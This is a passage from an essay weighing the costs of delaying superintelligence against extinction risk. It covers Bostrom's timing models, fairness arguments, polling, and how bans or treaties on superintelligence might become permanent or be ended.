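Poverty has a similar effect to old age. Bostrom argues that people whose lives are hard now have less to lose and more to gain. Under his timing formula, with 3% discounting and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone whose life would become twice as good should wait 6.7 years, and someone whose life would become four times as good should wait about five. The argument assumes the benefits would reach the poor, which is far from certain.

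The people who decide have their own interests. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons someone might want an early launch. Binder (2021) finds in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would make sense for humanity as a whole. An elderly head of state or company founder might have both kinds of reason to hurry.

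### Priority for the worst off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the sick, the old and the poor have the most to gain from speed, and their gains would count for more.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, in reply to the possible objection that these countries have young populations and young people can wait. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in remaining years among people now alive is much smaller, but it still exists.

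The argument also depends on how age affects who counts as badly off. If people with fewer years left are worse off, the old get priority and the best launch date moves earlier. If people who have lived fewer years are worse off, the young get priority, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks having lived less so far doesn't give the 10-year-old a stronger claim. It seems fairer to compare the total length of their lives, which is the same.

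The strongest challenge comes from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that it is bad to die before about 70, but that living much longer adds little because the person has already had a full life. If this is right, a successful launch would be worth much less, and the young would have the most to lose from a failed one.

If years after 70 count for nothing, the acceptable risk for a 20-year-old falls from 96% to about 6%. At current worldwide death rates, a 20-year-old can expect to live about 46 of the 50 years before 70, and a successful launch would raise that only to about 49. If it also made life twice as good, the acceptable risk would be a little over 50%. The full cup view is therefore a good reason for caution mainly if superintelligence would lengthen life without greatly improving it.

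Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness, pain and loneliness that often come with it. Superintelligence might remove those, and then a year at 90 could be as good as a year at 30. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in return for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

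This argument is convincing about the value of more life to an old person, but less convincing about fairness. Bostrom judges who is badly off by what would happen without superintelligence, but a failed launch would create a very badly off group. A child who dies in a failed launch at age five gets far less life than most people who die of disease during a delay. The average age at death is now about 63, while half of people alive are younger than about 31. Someone who gives priority to those who end up with the shortest lives, rather than those with the worst prospects beforehand, has a reason to wait.

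### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom could also mean the expected share of the population that dies at the launch. One critic tested this with an unpleasant case in which someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. Under Bostrom's simplest model, the deal is therefore worth taking, and it scores exactly the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies.

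The critic then argued that the gamble is worse than killing 97% of people for certain, for anyone who cares even a little about future generations, because the surviving 3% could rebuild. Since the certain killing is plainly horrible, the critic concluded that the gamble must be too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models add some of what it leaves out. He said there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology progress, even if the results are equally good or bad. He also pointed out that killing 97% of people would leave the survivors vastly better off than the victims. Some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance of surviving.

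The reply about the later models changes the numbers but doesn't solve the problem. The critic noted that Bostrom's timing model can recommend launching at a 32% risk if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The corresponding deal would kill about a third of humanity so that the rest could live much longer, and most people would surely reject that too.

The point about inequality does distinguish the two cases, but it is an odd defence of the gamble, because extinction would make everyone equal only by killing them all.

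The difference between killing people and allowing progress is more important. In the critic's deal, someone sets out to kill most of humanity, while a developer who launches superintelligence hopes that nobody will die. Many people think it is worse to kill someone on purpose than to expose them to a risk, so the critic's case probably makes the gamble look worse than it is. But launching superintelligence is still an act, and if 97% of people died because of it, "allowing progress" would understate the developer's role. If it matters how a death comes about, this also affects the case against a ban, since a ban's victims die of disease.

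### Does a ban harm the people who die waiting?

Most people think that pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull them out. Supporters of a ban can use this distinction between doing and allowing harm. They can argue that if superintelligence kills people, its developers caused those deaths, whereas if a patient dies of cancer during a ban, legislators only failed to prevent her death. In an online exchange about regulation, one supporter of restraint argued that people don't sue a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure, but they do sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer.

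An opponent of AI pauses answered with a different case. If a gunman forces a surgeon to stop an operation, the patient can fairly say that the gunman harmed her. A ban likewise uses force to stop companies that are willing to look for cures.

This is a strong reply. A government that decides not to fund medical research is failing to help, but one that forbids it is doing something closer to stopping a rescue. The cases still differ, because the surgeon is ready to treat a particular patient with a method that works and puts nobody else at risk, while nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe or whether it would find the cure.

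A better comparison is an ambulance driver who can reach a dying patient in time only by racing along a crowded pavement. A police officer who stops the ambulance prevents a rescue, but she doesn't wrong the patient, because the patient has no right to be saved in a way that is likely to kill bystanders. If the risk to them were one in a million, she should let the ambulance through, because people accept small risks from ambulances every day.

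The distinction between causing a death and preventing a rescue can't show that a ban is right however much harm it does, but it can reduce the benefit a ban needs to provide. On the middle estimate of lives lost, a one-year delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. If causing a death is ten times as bad as preventing a rescue, a reduction of about 0.02 points is enough. For someone who sees no moral difference between the two, the threshold remains 0.2 points.

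### What people say

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 63% said so, 19% said the pace was about right, and 2% said it was too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a similar result from an October poll by AP-NORC, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press. In that poll, eight in ten people wanted AI kept under human control, but they had little confidence in either major party to manage it.

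Many people also oppose superintelligence specifically. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters are against companies building it. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, reports even broader support for the American bill in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

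According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and they are optimistic about the scientific advances it might bring. This doesn't necessarily conflict with support for a ban on superintelligence, because someone can want ordinary AI to continue more slowly and superintelligence never to arrive. But not every complaint about speed is support for a ban.

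These polls suggest that a launch now would not have the consent Häggström asks for, at least in the United States. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the world, since Americans are only about 4% of the global population.

They also don't settle whether people would accept the cost of a ban. None of the reported results shows what risk of extinction people would accept for a longer life, or whether they would still support a ban if it delayed a cure for cancer by ten years. An older survey suggests that many people don't especially want the main benefit in Bostrom's models. In 2013, Pew asked Americans whether they would have medical treatment that let them live to at least 120, and 56% said no. Some of them may have imagined spending the extra decades frail rather than healthy.

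Opinions also don't clearly follow the interests of each age group. If they did, older people would want faster progress the most. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace of AI was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), the youngest adults were the most negative about AI. Among people under 30, 53% gave a negative answer and 9% a positive one, compared with 32% and 21% of people aged 65 and over.

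Bostrom expects such mismatches. Older people may think AI is more dangerous than younger people do, or doubt that it would help them in time. They may also care more about their grandchildren's safety than about extra years for themselves.

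## Would a ban end once it had served its purpose?

A ban may last much longer than its supporters intend. Suppose a government plans a ten-year ban that has an 80% chance of ending on time and a 20% chance of lasting 100 years. Its expected length (the average, weighted by probability) is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 years.

At the middle estimate of 15 million deaths per year of delay, a 28-year delay would mean 420 million deaths, compared with 150 million for the ban as planned. If ordinary research would find the same cures 20 years later than superintelligence would, the delay could cause at most about 300 million deaths, and the expected number would be about 180 million.

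For people alive now, though, a 100-year ban is almost as bad as a permanent one, because nearly all of them would die before it ended. The table shows this effect in Bostrom's basic model with realistic death rates, if research lowers the launch risk by 10% a year. The middle columns give the remaining life expectancy, in years, of people alive now.

| Launch risk today | Launch now | Ban ends after 10 years | 20% chance that it lasts 100 | Chance of lasting 100 years that cancels the gain |
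|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,200 | 970 | 7% |
| 50% | 700 | 1,070 | 870 | 36% |
| 80% | 280 | 940 | 760 | 73% |

If the launch risk is 20%, waiting ten years brings only a small gain, and even a 7% chance that the ban lasts 100 years cancels it. Someone who puts the launch risk at 80% can accept a much higher chance that the ban lasts too long.

### How a temporary ban could become permanent

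Bostrom warns that stigma and bureaucracy could turn a pause into a permanent ban. He thinks a moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes from a mass movement against AI, which could make the idea of superintelligence unacceptable. An agency that enforces a ban may also continue after the reason for the ban is gone. Its staff would depend on the ban for their jobs, and its head would take the blame if lifting the ban led to a disaster but get little credit if it brought cures sooner.

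Leaders might also keep postponing the launch as each new date arrived, because the decision is frightening. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but balks at the edge.

Something similar could happen if the people in charge are always young enough to gain from waiting. One group might plan to launch in a few decades, but by then a younger group with its own reasons for delay could have replaced it. In the basic model, a 50-year-old facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait nine years. If the decision always lay with people who had just turned 50, they would put off the launch until about year 16, when the risk would be below 4%. A 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. A government made up only of such people would therefore always gain by waiting another year, as long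 as research was still lowering the risk. People in real governments are much older, so this effect is more likely to lengthen a ban than to make it endless.

Some temporary bans have lasted far longer than planned. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. A national research programme then looked for harm to health or the environment and reported in 2012 that it had found none specific to these crops. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and has now renewed it at least four times. In Germany, the government ordered a three-month shutdown of the oldest nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and they never restarted. (Germany had already planned to phase out nuclear power before its brief change of course in 2010, so the accident was not the only reason.)

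Other pauses ended quickly. In 1974, biologists called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, and the next year they agreed on safety rules that let most of them resume. In 2014, the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it allowed funding again in 2017.

Four hand-picked cases can't show how likely a ban on superintelligence is to last too long. But the risk is probably lower if people who want to resume the work help write the rules for resuming it, as the biologists did. AI companies would certainly want to resume, but voters may fear superintelligence far more than they feared modified maize.

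### Which kinds of pause are hardest to end?

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A pause that a leading developer takes while it is ahead is the least likely to last too long, because competitors soon catch up. A national moratorium can last longer, although foreign competition puts pressure on the government to lift it. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because under tight global enforcement nobody could continue the work elsewhere.

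Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by the United States and China alone would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They therefore want global enforcement, but that would also remove the competition that might otherwise end an unnecessary ban. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

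Scher and colleagues also worry that a ban could end too soon. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, developers would need about 1/59,000 as much computing, and inspectors could no longer find dangerous projects by looking for large data centres. The proposed agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips. Even so, leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

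Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire in other ways besides lasting too long. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Poor rules could slow useful products without reducing the main danger. Development could move to secret projects, the military or less careful countries, and enforcement could give governments dangerous powers. A recession could make politics more hostile, some campaigners could turn violent, and a compute overhang could make the restart more abrupt. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and he acknowledges that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

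### Does waiting keep the option open?

Supporters of a ban can reply that, unlike extinction, a ban can be reversed, so waiting lets people decide later with better information about how dangerous superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that governments should prepare for a long halt, since they could still choose a shorter one if the problem turned out to be easier than expected.

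This is a good argument, but the option to launch later doesn't help people who die waiting, and it is worth little to everyone else if governments never use it. If humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of its potential, a permanent ban would forfeit most of the future's value.

Suppose a ten-year wait would lower the launch risk from 20% to 7%, and consider only humanity's long-term future. Launching now gives an 80% chance of success, while a ban that is certain to end gives 93%. If a future without superintelligence would be worth nothing, the ban is better only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 14%. If that future would be half as good as one with safe superintelligence, the limit rises to 30%. If it would be 90% as good, the ban is better even if it is certain to be permanent.

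The argument from reversibility is most convincing to people who think humanity could do very well without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with that premise and would regard never building it as a tragedy. But if launching superintelligence now carries a 99% risk of catastrophe, almost any chance that a ban ends well is better than launching.

A ban that ends after 100 years would harm future generations much less than a permanent one. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, waiting an extra 90 years adds roughly nine percentage points to the risk. Further safety research during that time could offset most of this by reducing the risk from launching superintelligence from 7% to almost nothing. But people alive now would lose nearly as much from a 100-year ban as from a permanent one, because almost all of them would die before it ended.

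### What have past delays cost?

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but India has never approved it. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay.

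They treated approval as a choice between acting now and keeping an option open, much like the choice over superintelligence. They then calculated how large the perceived costs of approval must have been to justify waiting, and got at least $199 million a year.

The estimate of lost life is not a very reliable measure of the harm done by the restrictions, because it assumes that farmers could have grown golden rice from the early 2000s. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a later version yielded less than local varieties in field trials, so some of the delay would have happened under any rules. Estimates of the harm done by banning superintelligence have the same problem, since nobody knows when it would otherwise arrive.

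There is better evidence on Germany's nuclear phase-out, because the reactors were already running. Using hourly data from power plants, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the lost electricity was replaced mostly by coal, gas and imports. Their 2019 working paper estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), put the total cost at €3–8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths. The increase in fossil fuel use is fairly certain, but the number of deaths is less so because it depends on models of how pollution spreads and harms people.

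These cases show that precaution can kill people whom nobody identifies as its victims. But neither rice nor a nuclear reactor could plausibly cause human extinction, so the cases don't show how many people a ban on superintelligence would kill.

### How could a law make sure that the ban ends?

The simplest way to make a ban end is to give it an expiry date. The American ban on assault weapons ended in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress didn't renew it. But legislators can also remove an expiry date. In 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but it later made 14 of them permanent. A fixed date also doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. None of the leading proposals includes an expiry date for its ban on superintelligence.

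Safety criteria would tie the end of the ban to its purpose. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions:

- Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a record of solving problems over several years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and stop dangerous AI from spreading.
- A cautious AI project exists under global monitoring.

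These are sensible conditions, but meeting all of them could take a very long time. If each had an 80% chance of being met within 20 years, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all four in that time would be only 41%. Scher and colleagues add that leaders might want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and international instability first. Each extra condition would make the ban more likely to continue after superintelligence had become safe enough to build.

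An earlier U.S. Senate bill from Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), sets a long list of conditions. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth, protect the climate and keep electricity bills from rising, among other things. Even then, the moratorium would continue until a law expressly ended it.

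Researchers also need some way to show that the criteria have been met. A ban that stops them from building advanced systems could prevent them from gathering that evidence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let its technical body authorise some specialised training runs, including for safety work. That would help, though evidence from weaker systems might not convince anyone that superintelligence would be safe. Bostrom thinks that a rule based on safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the standards could be hard to write precisely enough.

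The Statement on Superintelligence also requires strong public support before governments lift the prohibition. A referendum would be one way to measure that support, and it would give the launch of a superintelligence more legitimacy. But stigma could then keep the ban in place after scientists were satisfied, much as Swiss politicians kept their own ban after a reassuring report.

Periodic review makes governments reconsider a ban, but it achieves little if one country can block any change, as it could under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It. If 100 countries each had an independent 99% chance of agreeing to end the ban, the chance that all of them agreed would be only 37%. The draft makes changes hard in order to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. Smaller changes are easier, because a majority of its 15-member council could raise the limits on training. The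 agreement that MIRI summarises needs far fewer votes to amend. Its council would start with only the United States and China, but either could block a change.

Treaties without an end date can still collapse. The If Anyone Builds It notes cite the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. It would be bad for a ban on superintelligence to end this way, because countries that distrust each other might then race to build it whether or not it had become safe.

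A ban with an expiry date differs most from an open-ended one when governments can't agree, because it lapses unless they renew it, whereas an open-ended ban continues until they repeal it. Someone should prefer the open-ended ban if they expect the launch risk to be high in ten years, and the expiring one if they expect it to be low. As a compromise, a treaty could expire after ten years unless a majority of its members, after hearing from independent safety assessors, voted to renew it for another three. No single country could then prolong the ban, and governments would have to justify each renewal.
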